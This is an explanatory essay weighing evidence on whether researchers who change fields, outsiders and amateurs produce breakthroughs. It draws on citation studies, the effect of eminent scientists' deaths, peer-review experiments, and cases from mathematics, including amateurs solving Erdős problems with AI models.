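Papers with large pivots tend to have the unusual pairs but lack the conventional core, which puts them in the table's lower left-hand cell, where the hit rate is about average. In Hill and colleagues' data, these papers have a hit rate of 2.2%, well below average, so the missing core can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different databases and slightly different definitions of a hit. In a more careful test, Hill and colleagues compared papers with almost the same conventionality and adjusted for novelty. A full pivot still went with a drop of about ten points in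 the chance of a hit.

Researchers who change fields may therefore lack knowledge that a reference list doesn't show, such as which questions people in the new field care about or which results they distrust. They may also lack readers who know their name.

### Scientists who publish for a distant audience

Shi and Evans (2023) reached a much more encouraging conclusion for outsiders in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*. They define outsiders as authors whose past publications appeared in journals far from the one that published the paper being studied.

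They treated a surprising paper as one that a good forecaster would not have predicted. Their model learned from everything published up to a given year and then estimated which combinations would appear in the next. They did this separately for content, meaning the keywords that describe a paper, and for context, meaning the journals it cites. The model gives each keyword or journal i a profile θ, which divides it among a set of underlying fields d, and a popularity r. The expected frequency of a combination is

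λ = (Σ_d Π_i θ_id) × Π_i r_i

The first part is the chance that everything in the combination belongs to the same field, and the second raises the estimate for popular items. Suppose there are only two fields, physics and biology. A physics journal has the profile (0.9, 0.1) and a biology journal (0.1, 0.9). Two physics journals have a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 chance of belonging to the same field. A physics journal and a biology journal have a 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 chance, so a paper that cites both is more surprising.

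Given a real combination of biomedical keywords and a random one of the same size, the forecasting model identified the real one 98% of the time. Shi and Evans then scored the surprise of about ten million biomedical papers published by 2000, which had had time to collect citations. They counted the most cited 10% from each year as hits. Papers with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely to be hits as a random paper, and those with the most surprising content were twice as likely. Papers that were highly surprising on both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

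Content novelty and context novelty were almost unrelated. A 1997 paper on BLAST, the family of programs for searching DNA and protein databases, was in the 97th percentile for context novelty but the 15th for content novelty. It drew on computing as well as biology but reported no surprising biological finding, and it became one of the most cited papers ever.

Nobel-winning papers had the opposite profile, with high content novelty and below-average context novelty. Shi and Evans think this is because disciplines give prizes for surprises within their own borders and undervalue work that crosses them. That may be right, but it could also be that prizes tend to go to findings, while tools also attract citations because people in many fields use them. Ratings by biomedical experts fit this second explanation. Their "new finding" label was associated mainly with content novelty, and their "technical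 advance", "controversial" and "interesting hypothesis" labels with context novelty. Whatever the reason, crossing boundaries helps produce breakthroughs as measured by citations, but not as measured by Nobel Prizes.

Context novelty also has a flaw that could inflate its link with citations. The formula multiplies one number for every journal cited, so longer reference lists look less probable. Twenty physics journals with the profile above have a joint probability of 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 0.12, which makes citing them more "surprising" than citing one physics journal and one biology journal (0.18). Papers with long reference lists also tend to receive more citations. Unless Shi and Evans corrected for length, long lists may explain part of the fourfold advantage.

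### The expedition result

The result most relevant to outsiders uses a different measure. Shi and Evans scored each biomedical paper's authors in three ways. Career novelty is high when an author has published in an unusual mixture of journals, and team novelty is high when the members' journals together make an unusual mixture. Expedition novelty is the average distance between the authors' past journals and the new paper's journal. The distance between a past journal i and the new journal v is 1 − θ_i · θ_v. If a physicist whose only past publication is in the physics journal above now publishes in the biology journal, her expedition novelty is 1 − 0.18, or 0.82. If she publishes in the physics journal again, it is 0.18.

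Papers with the greatest expedition novelty were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, so roughly 35% of them were. Career and team novelty were less strongly linked to hits. The link with expedition novelty was stronger in physics but absent in patents. Shi and Evans conclude that the most surprising successes come more from scientists taking their discipline's approach to a problem in another discipline than from interdisciplinary careers or mixed teams. They call this an association and ask for experiments to test whether expeditions cause the success.

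The formula can overstate novelty for papers in general journals. Suppose the model has 20 underlying fields and a journal like *Science* belongs equally to all of them, with a profile of 0.05 in each. Its overlap with any journal, including itself, is then 0.05, so anyone who publishes in it gets an expedition novelty of 0.95, even a biologist who has never published anywhere else. Papers in *Science* also get many citations whoever writes them. If the model spreads general journals this widely, some of the most surprising "expeditions" are papers by insiders who got into a famous journal. Comparing distant and local authors within the same journal would show how much this matters.

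### Can both results be right?

The two studies could both be right, although neither tests this explanation. Pivot size measures how unfamiliar a paper's sources are to its author, while expedition novelty measures how unfamiliar its audience is. A physicist could apply her usual technique to a protein, cite the physics papers she always cites, and publish in a biology journal. Her pivot size would be close to 0 and her expedition novelty would be 0.82. Another physicist might spend a year reading biology, cite only biology, and publish in her usual physics journal. Her pivot size would be close to 1 and her expedition novelty only 0.18. If bringing known methods to a new audience helps and working from unfamiliar sources doesn't, both studies would have found what they did.

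The first physicist is in the position of InnoCentive's crystallographer, whose method was strange only to the people with the problem.

Hill and colleagues' results support part of this explanation. When they compared papers by the same author in the same journal, which keeps the audience roughly constant, a full pivot was still associated with a drop of 3.1 points, compared with 4.1 across all of an author's papers. About three-quarters of the penalty therefore remains when the audience stays roughly the same, so unfamiliar sources do seem to be a handicap apart from any change in audience.

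The rest of the explanation is weaker. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite journals similar to the one they are publishing in about five times as heavily as distant ones, probably to please reviewers. A physicist who publishes in a biology journal will therefore usually cite a lot of biology, and her pivot size will rise along with her expedition novelty. The forecaster of Covid-19, for example, had a pivot size of 0.95, even though someone who moves from modelling crime to modelling an epidemic is probably applying familiar mathematics to a new subject. So the explanation covers only researchers who keep citing their old literature when they publish in a new field, and nobody knows how many of Shi and Evans's expeditions were like that.

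Editors and reviewers seem to distinguish between the two kinds of crossing. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, a study of peer review, found that an interdisciplinary topic and an interdisciplinary knowledge base were associated with different review outcomes, in some cases in opposite directions. The associations were modest, though, so they are unlikely to account for the wide gap between these two studies.

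Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Hill and colleagues compared each paper with others in its own field, whereas Shi and Evans compared it with all biomedical papers from the same year. Suppose that 15% of cancer papers are among the most-cited tenth of biomedical papers, but only 5% of anatomy papers are. An average anatomist who becomes an average cancer researcher then triples her chance of a hit by Shi and Evans's definition, while her chance by Hill and colleagues' definition stays the same.

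The period also matters, because Shi and Evans's biomedical results stop in 2000, while Hill and colleagues' continue to 2015, by which time the penalty had grown. The simplest way to settle the matter would be to calculate both measures for the same papers, count hits within each field and leave out general journals. It would then be worth comparing four groups of authors, split by whether their sources are familiar to them and whether their audience is.

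### What the citation counts leave out

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned an evaluation of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the result but thought the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also thought the results might reflect how long rewards take to arrive, or changes in journals' preferences, and did not find it obvious that journals were a better basis for the measure than fields.

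The published version addresses some of this. Hill and colleagues recalculated pivot size using 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals, and the penalty remained, although by this measure only 5% of papers had a pivot size above 0.5. They also found a similar penalty whether they counted citations for two, five or ten years. These counts would still miss recognition that takes longer than ten years, and some of the discoveries that people most like to credit to outsiders, such as continental drift, took much longer to be recognized.

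They also checked whether the database had merged people with the same name, which would create large false pivots. They looked up 158 papers by hand, attributed to ten authors with pivot sizes above 0.95, and confirmed the author of 96% of them.

The evaluator's point about benefits is harder to answer, because pivot size mostly measures the start of a move. Suppose 100 chemists move into biology, and 2% of their papers are hits in the first three years and 8% after that. In the main analysis, the early papers count as large pivots with few hits. The later papers count as small pivots with many hits, because by then the chemists' last three years of work are all in biology. Their successful move would therefore strengthen the evidence for a penalty. Hill and colleagues did find a similar penalty when they compared each paper with everything the author had written before. This weakens the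 objection but doesn't remove it, because a long run of biology papers will gradually outweigh the chemistry ones.

The study leaves out anyone with fewer than five publications, so it provides no evidence about amateurs or a clockmaker who publishes one remarkable thing.

Most of these figures also cover only published papers. To account for unpublished work, Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, which are papers posted online before any journal has accepted them. Nearly all of the preprints with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest pivots were. If the 2.2% hit rate for published papers applies, only about 1.5% of all papers with pivots that large become hits. Hill and colleagues describe this reduction as two-thirds, but their figures imply one-third. Some of the unpublished papers were presumably bad, and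 established scientists may have kept some of the others out of journals.

The same adjustment would shrink Shi and Evans's result. They say the high impact of surprising papers probably depends on how much scepticism those papers had to survive in peer review. If journals accepted 90% of ordinary papers but only half of distant expeditions (these numbers are invented), 9% of submitted ordinary papers and about 17.5% of submitted expeditions would become hits. The advantage would fall from 3.5-fold to about twofold, and it would disappear only if journals rejected around three-quarters of the expeditions.

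A *Nature* editorial responding to the study said that science should encourage and reward researchers willing to explore, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. How much encouragement makes sense depends on the cause of the penalty. If newcomers do equally good work that is overlooked, a fairer hearing would help. If they do worse work because they know less, rewarding them for moving would mostly fund weaker papers, unless the reward also funded time to learn.

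A move to a new field can be worth funding even if it lowers the quality of a scientist's work. Moving to a new broad field lowers the chance of a hit by about 40%, so a scientist who would have had ten hits in her old field can expect six in the new one. A funder has good reason to pay for the move if it values a hit in the new field at least 1.7 times as much, because the field is short of people or its problems are urgent, but not if it values all hits equally.

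## Do established scientists keep outsiders out?

Established scientists do keep outsiders out to some extent, at least in the life sciences. After an eminent life scientist dies, people who never worked with that scientist publish about 8% more in the scientist's subfields than they otherwise would have, and most of the extra papers come from people new to the subfield. Outsiders could therefore probably achieve more than their record shows. But the effect on any one subfield is small, and the newcomers often came from nearby areas. Reviewer bias also explains little of why researchers who change fields are poorly cited.

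### When an eminent scientist dies

Fields with a famous leader differ in many ways from fields without one, so simply comparing the two can't show whether leaders put newcomers off. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) therefore studied fields whose leader had died, because the timing of a death usually has nothing to do with the state of the field.

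Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, academy membership or early-career awards. Of these "stars", 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The researchers call these deaths premature only because the stars were still active. The median age at death was 61, and the oldest star was 91. At least 185 of the deaths were sudden.

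The researchers then defined each star's subfields. They began with the papers from the star's final five years of life on which the star was last author, a position that in the life sciences normally goes to the head of the laboratory. For each paper, they collected the articles that PubMed, a US government database of biomedical research, lists as related. Each paper and its related articles counted as one subfield. PubMed's program finds related articles by comparing subject keywords and the words in titles and abstracts. It does not use information about who cited or worked with whom. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and therefore 12 subfields. One contains a 1998 article on how yeast forms spores and 72 related articles.

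The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them. As controls, the researchers took papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star within five years of the dead star's age. This gave 31,142 control subfields. They compared the change in papers per year after a death with the change in the controls over the same period.

After a star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 21% relative to the controls, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. These counts exclude the star's own papers. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield that would have produced 100, a death led to about 2 fewer papers by co-authors and about 8 more by other people. The net gain of roughly 5% could be due to chance.

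The 8.6% increase is relative to subfields whose star didn't die. In the raw averages, papers in both kinds of subfield peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but the decline was slower where the star had died. The typical subfield got about 3.3 papers a year from people who had never worked with the star, so the increase amounts to one extra paper every three or four years.

The increase was much larger among highly cited papers. The number of papers in the bottom three-quarters by citations did not clearly change, but the number between the top 25% and the top 5% rose by 13%, between the top 5% and the top 1% by 26%, and in the top 1% by 38%.

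### Who the newcomers were

To find out who wrote the extra papers, Azoulay and colleagues calculated what share of each author's earlier publications belonged to the star's subfield. The growth came mainly from people with little or no earlier work there, rather than from the star's established competitors. About half of the papers in the data had authors who had never published in the subfield. Only 1.24% were by scientists publishing for the first time anywhere, so these outsiders were mostly experienced researchers.

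This is a loose definition of an outsider. The average subfield contained about 76 articles when the star died, so a yeast geneticist who had spent twenty years on cell division could count as an outsider to Herskowitz's subfield on spores. The result held when the researchers measured overlap with all of a star's subfields, but these are still narrow topics. The authors whose backgrounds they could check all worked at US medical schools or had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Few of them are likely to have moved as far from their own field as the crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem for InnoCentive.

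The newcomers' additional papers dealt with the subfield's mainstream topics, but the growth came from papers that cited nothing in the subfield, and the additional papers drew on more recent work. One would expect this pattern from researchers who apply their own field's literature to another field's question, which may also explain the successful expeditions that Shi and Evans describe. There was no sign in the disruption index that the newcomers had overturned the star's work.

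The stars' subfields were not closed to newcomers either. Nine-tenths of the subfields in the sample were controls, whose stars were alive. If newcomers also wrote about half of the papers in those subfields, the stars at most discouraged some others from entering.

### What kept them out

The stars seldom had formal power to block anyone. In the five years before they died, only 3 of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and only 3 edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure is enough to put people off. After a star died, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% in the subfields of the more cited half of the stars and by 4% in those of the less cited half. The rise was 18% for the better-funded stars and 1% for the less-funded ones.

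The star's surviving colleagues may matter too. After the death of one of the more cited stars, entry rose by 22% in subfields whose articles were only loosely related and by 7% in tightly focused ones. It rose by 14% where few or none of the star's co-authors had recently sat on grant panels, and fell by about 8% where more of them had, though that fall could easily be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues warn that these comparisons show correlations. Although the deaths were close to random, the kind of subfield a star worked in was not.

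Researchers who were never intimidated by a star scientist might still enter the field after the star dies, because the star is no longer there to answer many of the best questions first. Under either explanation, the star's presence kept people out, but good ideas went unheard only if intimidation was the reason.

### Were the newcomers better scientists?

The jump in highly cited papers seems to support this. If non-collaborators would otherwise have written 1,000 papers, with 20 in the top 1%, the increases above would bring them to 1,086 papers, with about 27.5 in the top 1%. If all the additional top papers were among the 86 extra ones, nearly 9% of the extra papers would be in the top 1%, more than four times the usual rate.

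This doesn't show that outsiders do better work than insiders, because the entrants chose when to move in, and someone with a strong idea for a subfield has more reason to enter it. Some of their citations might otherwise have gone to the star's next papers. The comparison is also with non-collaborators' papers in other subfields, so it leaves out whatever the star would have discovered.

The newcomers' total output didn't rise either, because they wrote fewer papers elsewhere, and nobody knows how important those papers would have been. The gains were largest in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum, so newcomers may have done better partly because they followed someone past their peak.

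In the 2015 working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published version is more cautious. It draws no policy conclusions and suggests that gatekeeping can help a young field, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's work.

### Do older scientists resist new theories?

The article's title comes from the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins "because its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. This claim, known as Planck's principle, is about what people believe, whereas the deaths study measured where people publish. A subfield can gain newcomers even if nobody resisted a theory. Planck's principle is also about who accepts a new theory, unlike Kuhn's remark about the very young and the very new, which is about who proposes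 one.

Albert Einstein, who spent his later career opposing quantum mechanics, is a favourite example of an older scientist resisting new ideas, and Pittwire opens its report on ageing scientists with him. Studies of larger groups give much weaker evidence that age has this effect. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) studied when British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among the great majority who had accepted it by 1869, age made no difference to how quickly they did so. The few who still rejected it were almost ten years older on average. Popular summaries such as Hektoen International's, which reports that age had no influence, leave out these holdouts. Planck was partly right about them, but most of their colleagues accepted evolution within a decade, too quickly for deaths to be the main reason.

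In geology, by contrast, the sociologist Peter Messeri (1988) found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. He distinguished between periods when accepting a theory is risky, because most colleagues think it heretical, and periods when it is safe. A professor with a secure post can support a heretical theory at less risk, but a junior researcher who needs a job may be wiser to wait. If that is right, younger scientists may think of more new theories and still be slower to support them in public.

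Azoulay and colleagues note that tests of Planck's principle have generally given it little support. They suggest that scientists can't ignore a real revolution for long, but that everyday research leaves more room for rivalry and influence. This distinction also makes it easier to see how young biomedical researchers can be quicker to try new ideas, as Packalen and Bhattacharya found, without older ones being slower to accept a new theory. Adopting a laboratory technique takes time and training, whereas accepting that continents move takes a senior geologist relatively little of either.

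### How experts judge unfamiliar proposals

Established scientists also affect newcomers by reviewing their grant applications. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this in a real competition at an American medical school, which received 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormone system. Each of 142 accomplished medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. They worked alone and did not see the applicants' names.

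Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a reviewer was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. The closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. Because reviewers were assigned at random, their expertise must have caused the difference. Experts probably notice more faults. The reviewers didn't seem to be protecting themselves from competition, because scores fell gradually as reviewers got closer to the proposal's subject, with no sudden drop for direct rivals, and senior reviewers behaved like junior ones.

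If anything, this should help outsiders. A hormone specialist should judge a physicist's proposal about hormones less harshly than another specialist's, because the physicist's is probably further from the specialist's own expertise.

Novelty may count against outsiders. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed. After adjusting for the applicant's record, the topic and the form of the proposal, they found that the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points below the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, and a little novelty raised scores.

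This result is much less secure than the one about expertise. Novelty can't be assigned at random, and without the adjustments the gap is only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. The estimate also uses just 689 scores, which cover around 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel proposals may have worse prospects on average, in which case the reviewers were right.

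A blind experiment can't detect favouritism towards people the reviewers know. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their findings with Danielle Li's 2015 study of NIH committees, which discuss applications openly and know who wrote them. Li found that applicants who had cited a committee's members were more likely to win a grant, but also that the committees were better at judging the quality of those applications, so familiarity both favours insiders and makes reviews more accurate.

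### How long novel papers wait

Citations can also be slow to arrive. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed about 660,000 research articles from 2001 for 15 years. They measured novelty by finding pairs of journals in a paper's reference list that no paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair adds 1 − s to the paper's score, where s runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more the two journals tend to be cited alongside the same other journals. A new pair of fairly unrelated journals, with s at 0.2, adds 0.8. About 89% of papers scored zero, and they called the top 1% in each field highly novel.

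They illustrate the measure with a 2004 paper on a microscope that automatically slices and photographs brain tissue, a method researchers have since used to trace connections between neurons. The paper cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, giving the paper a total score of 5.79. The paper did not reach the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

Over 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than other papers of reaching the top 1% by citations, which would raise a typical 1% chance to about 1.6%. They also had 15% higher odds of being in the least-cited tenth. For about the first two years they were less likely than other papers to be highly cited, and they moved clearly ahead only in the fourth year.

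Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds than ordinary papers of being among those most cited by other fields, but no higher odds of being among those most cited by their own. In their own field, they trailed ordinary papers for the first seven years.

Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. In the raw averages, their journals had higher impact factors, and the shortfall appears only after adjusting for field and other differences. Adjusting for field is sensible, but the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that editors are turning these papers away, since authors who expect a rejection may send unusual papers to less prominent journals.

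### Could bias explain the poor results of people who change fields?

Delayed recognition explains little of the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues found, because the penalty is about as large after ten years of citations as after two. If large pivots were mostly novel papers that take longer to be recognized, they should have begun to catch up by the fourth year, as Wang and colleagues' novel papers did.

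Journals' decisions can't explain much of the penalty either. Most of it remains among papers by the same author in the same journal, so even if prejudice were the only reason field-changers published in worse journals, it would account for only about a quarter of the penalty.

Readers are a more plausible source of bias. Biologists may overlook a good paper because they have never heard of the physicist who wrote it, and this could happen in any journal and last longer than ten years. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers do better in other fields than in their own, which fits the idea that a field neglects unusual work, but they didn't record whether the authors were newcomers. Investors also valued inventors' patents less when they were far from the inventors' earlier work, which counts against neglect by readers as the full explanation.

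A scientist who stays out of a subfield because of its star publishes nothing there, so she cannot lower the average citations of those who do enter. The deaths study suggests that some of these deterred scientists would have written highly cited papers. That is a reason to think outsiders make fewer breakthroughs than they could, but not that those who already change fields do better work than their citations suggest.

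## What have amateurs and outsiders contributed to mathematics?

People with no research training in mathematics have settled a few well-known problems, mostly about shapes, colourings and whole numbers. Outsiders with advanced training, in a neighbouring subject or in mathematics itself, have solved deeper ones. Since late 2025 amateurs using AI models have settled several more, but the models supplied most of the ideas.

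Mathematics is a useful test because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, and a mathematician who doubts an unknown author can check the argument. But she has to be willing to spend the time, and some correct proofs by outsiders went unread for years.

### Who the outsiders were

Marjorie Rice, a San Diego homemaker who had studied no mathematics beyond high school, is the classic example of a contributor with no research training. In the 1970s she followed Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, which had reported that mathematicians had a complete list of the convex pentagons that can tile a floor. Another reader soon found a type missing from the list. Rice invented her own notation and found four more by 1977. The mathematician Doris Schattschneider checked her work and publicized it.

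Aubrey de Grey trained in computer science and is best known for his work on ageing. He also worked on the problem of how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5* (2018), de Grey explains that mathematicians had known since 1950 that the answer was between four and seven. He ruled out four by building a set of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with only four colours.

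Specialists then improved his construction. In *Computing Small Unit-Distance Graphs with Chromatic Number 5* (2018), the computer scientist Marijn Heule cut the network to 553 points, and *Coloring distance graphs on the plane* (2022) gives the record as 509. *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5* (Parts, 2020) gives a proof that a patient reader can check without a computer.

Other outsiders are professionals from another specialty. Adam Marcus, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava, who worked on networks, algorithms and combinatorics, solved the Kadison–Singer problem, which specialists in operator theory had studied since 1959.

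Others had the right training but little standing. Kurt Heegner had a doctorate and worked outside the universities, partly as a radio engineer. In 1952 he published a proof of Gauss's conjecture that exactly nine number systems of a certain kind allow only one way of factorising each number. Experts thought the proof had a serious gap. In the 1960s, Alan Baker and Harold Stark found proofs that everyone accepted. Stark then showed that the gap in Heegner's proof was minor, but Heegner had died in 1965.

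Thomas Royen was a retired statistics professor from a small German technical university when he proved the Gaussian correlation inequality in 2014, at 67. In two dimensions, the inequality applies to darts that scatter around a bullseye in a bell curve. If half of them land in a circle centred on the bullseye and 40% in a rectangle centred there, then at least 20% land in both. Royen published the proof in an obscure journal, and few experts noticed until two Polish mathematicians wrote up his argument more than a year later.

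### The hat

Most shapes that can cover an endless floor can do so in a repeating pattern. An aperiodic monotile is a single shape that can cover the floor, but never in a repeating pattern. In the 1960s Robert Berger found a set of 20,426 tiles with this property, and in the 1970s Roger Penrose got the number down to two. Nobody knew whether one shape could do it.

David Smith, a retired printing technician in Yorkshire, explored tilings as a hobby. In November 2022 he tried a shape made of eight identical kites, now known as the hat. According to *An aperiodic monotile* (Smith, Myers and colleagues, 2023), he worked mostly by hand, with some help from a free puzzle-solving program. He could keep adding copies, but he found no block of them that repeated. He got stuck on large patches, as *Planar aperiodic tile sets* (2023) describes, and turned to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the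 University of Waterloo whom he knew from an online group of tiling enthusiasts.

Kaplan had a program that counts how many complete rings of copies can surround a shape. The record among shapes that can't cover the plane was six rings, and the hat reached 16. Joseph Myers, a software developer, had a program that looks for periodic tilings and measures how complicated the simplest one is. The record was 10, and the program showed that if the hat had a repeating pattern at all, its number was at least 64. So either the hat could cover the plane but only in patterns that never repeat, or it would break one of the two records by a wide margin.

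To find out which, Smith and Kaplan studied computer-generated patches of hats. They noticed that mirror-image hats were rare and evenly spread, each surrounded by three ordinary hats in the same arrangement. With Myers and the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss, they grouped the hats into clusters that combine into larger clusters of the same kinds, and so on without end. This proves that hats can cover the plane. To rule out repeating patterns, the team first used a long computer check of cases, which two of them programmed separately.

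After Smith discovered a second shape with the same property, Myers found a more elegant argument. The hat's edges have two lengths. Shrinking one to zero turns the hat into a shape made of eight equilateral triangles, shrinking the other turns it into a shape made of four, and both shapes still tile the plane. If hats could form a repeating pattern, the corresponding tilings by these two shapes would repeat too, and the repeating block of one would contain twice as many triangles as that of the other. The team proved that the two grids of repeats would also have to be the same shape, so distances between repeats, measured in triangle sides, would be √2 times as long in one as in the other. But the ratio of two distances between points of a triangular grid can be √3, 2 or √7, and never √2, so hats cannot form a repeating pattern.

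The specialists had missed the hat because they were searching other kinds of shapes. Myers had searched trillions of shapes made from squares, hexagons or equilateral triangles without finding any hint of an aperiodic one. Smith and colleagues suggest that kites may be unusually promising because their edges lie along two triangular grids at once. The hat is made of only eight kites, so either program would probably have flagged it quickly if someone had tried kites.

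Luck mattered too. *The Path to Aperiodic Monotiles* (Kaplan, 2025) reports that a later search of 500 billion shapes made from kites found nothing unusual apart from Smith's two. But Smith also recognised that the hat was odd, and he knew whom to ask. He would not have had a proof if he had worked alone.

### The Kadison–Singer problem

Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer asked whether, in a mathematical model of quantum mechanics, complete information about one set of compatible measurements always determines the results of all the others. They suspected it didn't. The question concerns infinite-dimensional spaces and seems unrelated to networks, Spielman's usual subject.

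Operator theorists had done much of the work of connecting the two by showing, over several decades, that the answer would be yes if certain simpler statements were true. In 2004 Nik Weaver reduced the problem to a question about dividing a finite list of vectors (arrows with a length and a direction) into two groups. In *Interlacing Families II* (2013), Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava proved Weaver's statement and another that specialists had formulated, and relied on the earlier reductions for the rest of the proof.

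Weaver's version starts with many short vectors. The amount a vector covers a direction is the squared length of its shadow in that direction, and the vectors' total cover is 1 in every direction. The task is to split them into two groups that each provide about half the cover in every direction. This can't work if the vectors are long. With one horizontal and one vertical vector of length 1, one of the groups gets no horizontal cover. If we replace each with two parallel vectors of length 1/√2, putting one from each pair in each group splits the cover exactly in half.

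Tossing a coin to assign each vector to one of two groups almost works. Suppose that 100 equal vectors point in each of many perpendicular directions. The chance that all 100 vectors for one direction land in the same group is about one in 10³⁰, but with enough directions it will almost certainly happen somewhere. Here the vectors are easy to split by hand, but there is no obvious way to do so when they point at awkward angles to one another.

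Marcus and colleagues proved that if no vector has a squared length above δ, some split gives each group at most (1/√2 + √δ)² of the cover in any direction. In the example, δ is 0.01, so the limit is 65%, however many directions there are.

Their method turns each possible split into a polynomial whose largest root is the cover in the most heavily covered direction, and then averages the polynomials. It is usually hard to learn much about the roots of polynomials from their average. For example, the average of (x − 1)(x − 2) and (x − 3)(x − 4) is x² − 5x + 7, which has no real roots. But if the roots overlap in the right way, at least one polynomial has a largest root no bigger than that of the average. The average of (x − 1)(x − 3) and (x − 2)(x − 4) has a largest root of about 3.37, and the largest root of (x − 1)(x − 3) is 3. Marcus and colleagues showed that the roots of the polynomials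 in Weaver's problem overlap in this way, and then bounded the largest root of the average.

Spielman and Srivastava brought relevant experience to the problem. They had been working on how to thin out a network while preserving its important properties, which also involves choosing vectors without neglecting any direction. The mathematician Gil Kalai told Spielman about the resemblance, and finding the proof then took about five years. The operator theorists had the right question by 2004 but lacked these tools. Other mathematicians now use them, and *An Improved Upper Bound for the Bilu-Linial Conjecture via Interlacing Families* (2026) applies them to a problem about networks.

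Marcus and colleagues were outsiders only to operator theory. Two worked at Yale and one at Microsoft Research, and they were leading experts in the techniques the solution needed. InnoCentive's crystallographer was similarly expert in the techniques her solution needed.

### What the amateurs' problems have in common

Rice, de Grey and Smith each found a mathematical object. A beginner can understand in a few minutes what they were looking for, and can test candidates with a pencil or an ordinary computer. Bad candidates usually fail quickly. Heegner and Royen, who had research training, instead produced arguments that an expert had to follow from start to finish.

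That difference affects whose claims get checked. Suppose a specialist receives 100 claimed proofs, one of them correct, and needs ten hours to check each. Finding the correct one could take 1,000 hours. If the 100 claims are shapes that a program can test in a minute each, she needs less than two hours. Royen's proof reached one expert, Bo'az Klartag, in a batch of three. He checked one of the others, found an error and set the rest aside, including Royen's, for lack of time. The clear tests that helped outsiders in contests matter in mathematics too, because a proof that experts could check may still go unread.

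Nobody has counted the failed attempts by amateurs and outsiders. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that every mathematician with a public email address is familiar with the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences stopped reading claims to have squared the circle.

Amateurs' known successes come from a narrow part of mathematics. It is hard to find a modern case of an untrained person settling a major question in algebraic geometry or operator theory, for example, where understanding the question can take years of study. This is more likely because hardly any amateurs get far enough to try than because they lack talent for these subjects.

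### Amateurs with AI models

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them easy to state. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, put them on a website and added a comment section in August 2025. Some of its most active users had no mathematical career, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, made progress on one problem without AI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, thought he had found a flaw in the argument, but van Doorn convinced him it was correct.

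In December 2025 Liam Price and Kevin Barreto began giving batches of these problems to AI models. Barreto was a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price had no advanced training. (Quanta Magazine reports that Price left college before finishing, but *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that he had not yet attended university. Both could be true if the college was an English sixth-form college.) On Christmas morning they announced a solution to problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. In January they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody found an earlier solution.

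Their most important result was on problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets, meaning sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Each number a in the set adds 1/(a log a) to the set's score. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if all the numbers are large, the score can't be much more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved an upper limit of about 1.4 but got stuck there.

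Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt without knowing any of this history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The output contained a proof based on a formula well known in related areas. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea as a random process that divides a number repeatedly until it reaches 1. From 12, for example, the process has a 28% chance of moving to 6, a 28% chance of moving to 3 and a 44% chance of moving to 4. These probabilities are log 2, log 2 and log 3, each divided by log 12, and they add up to 1 because log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3.

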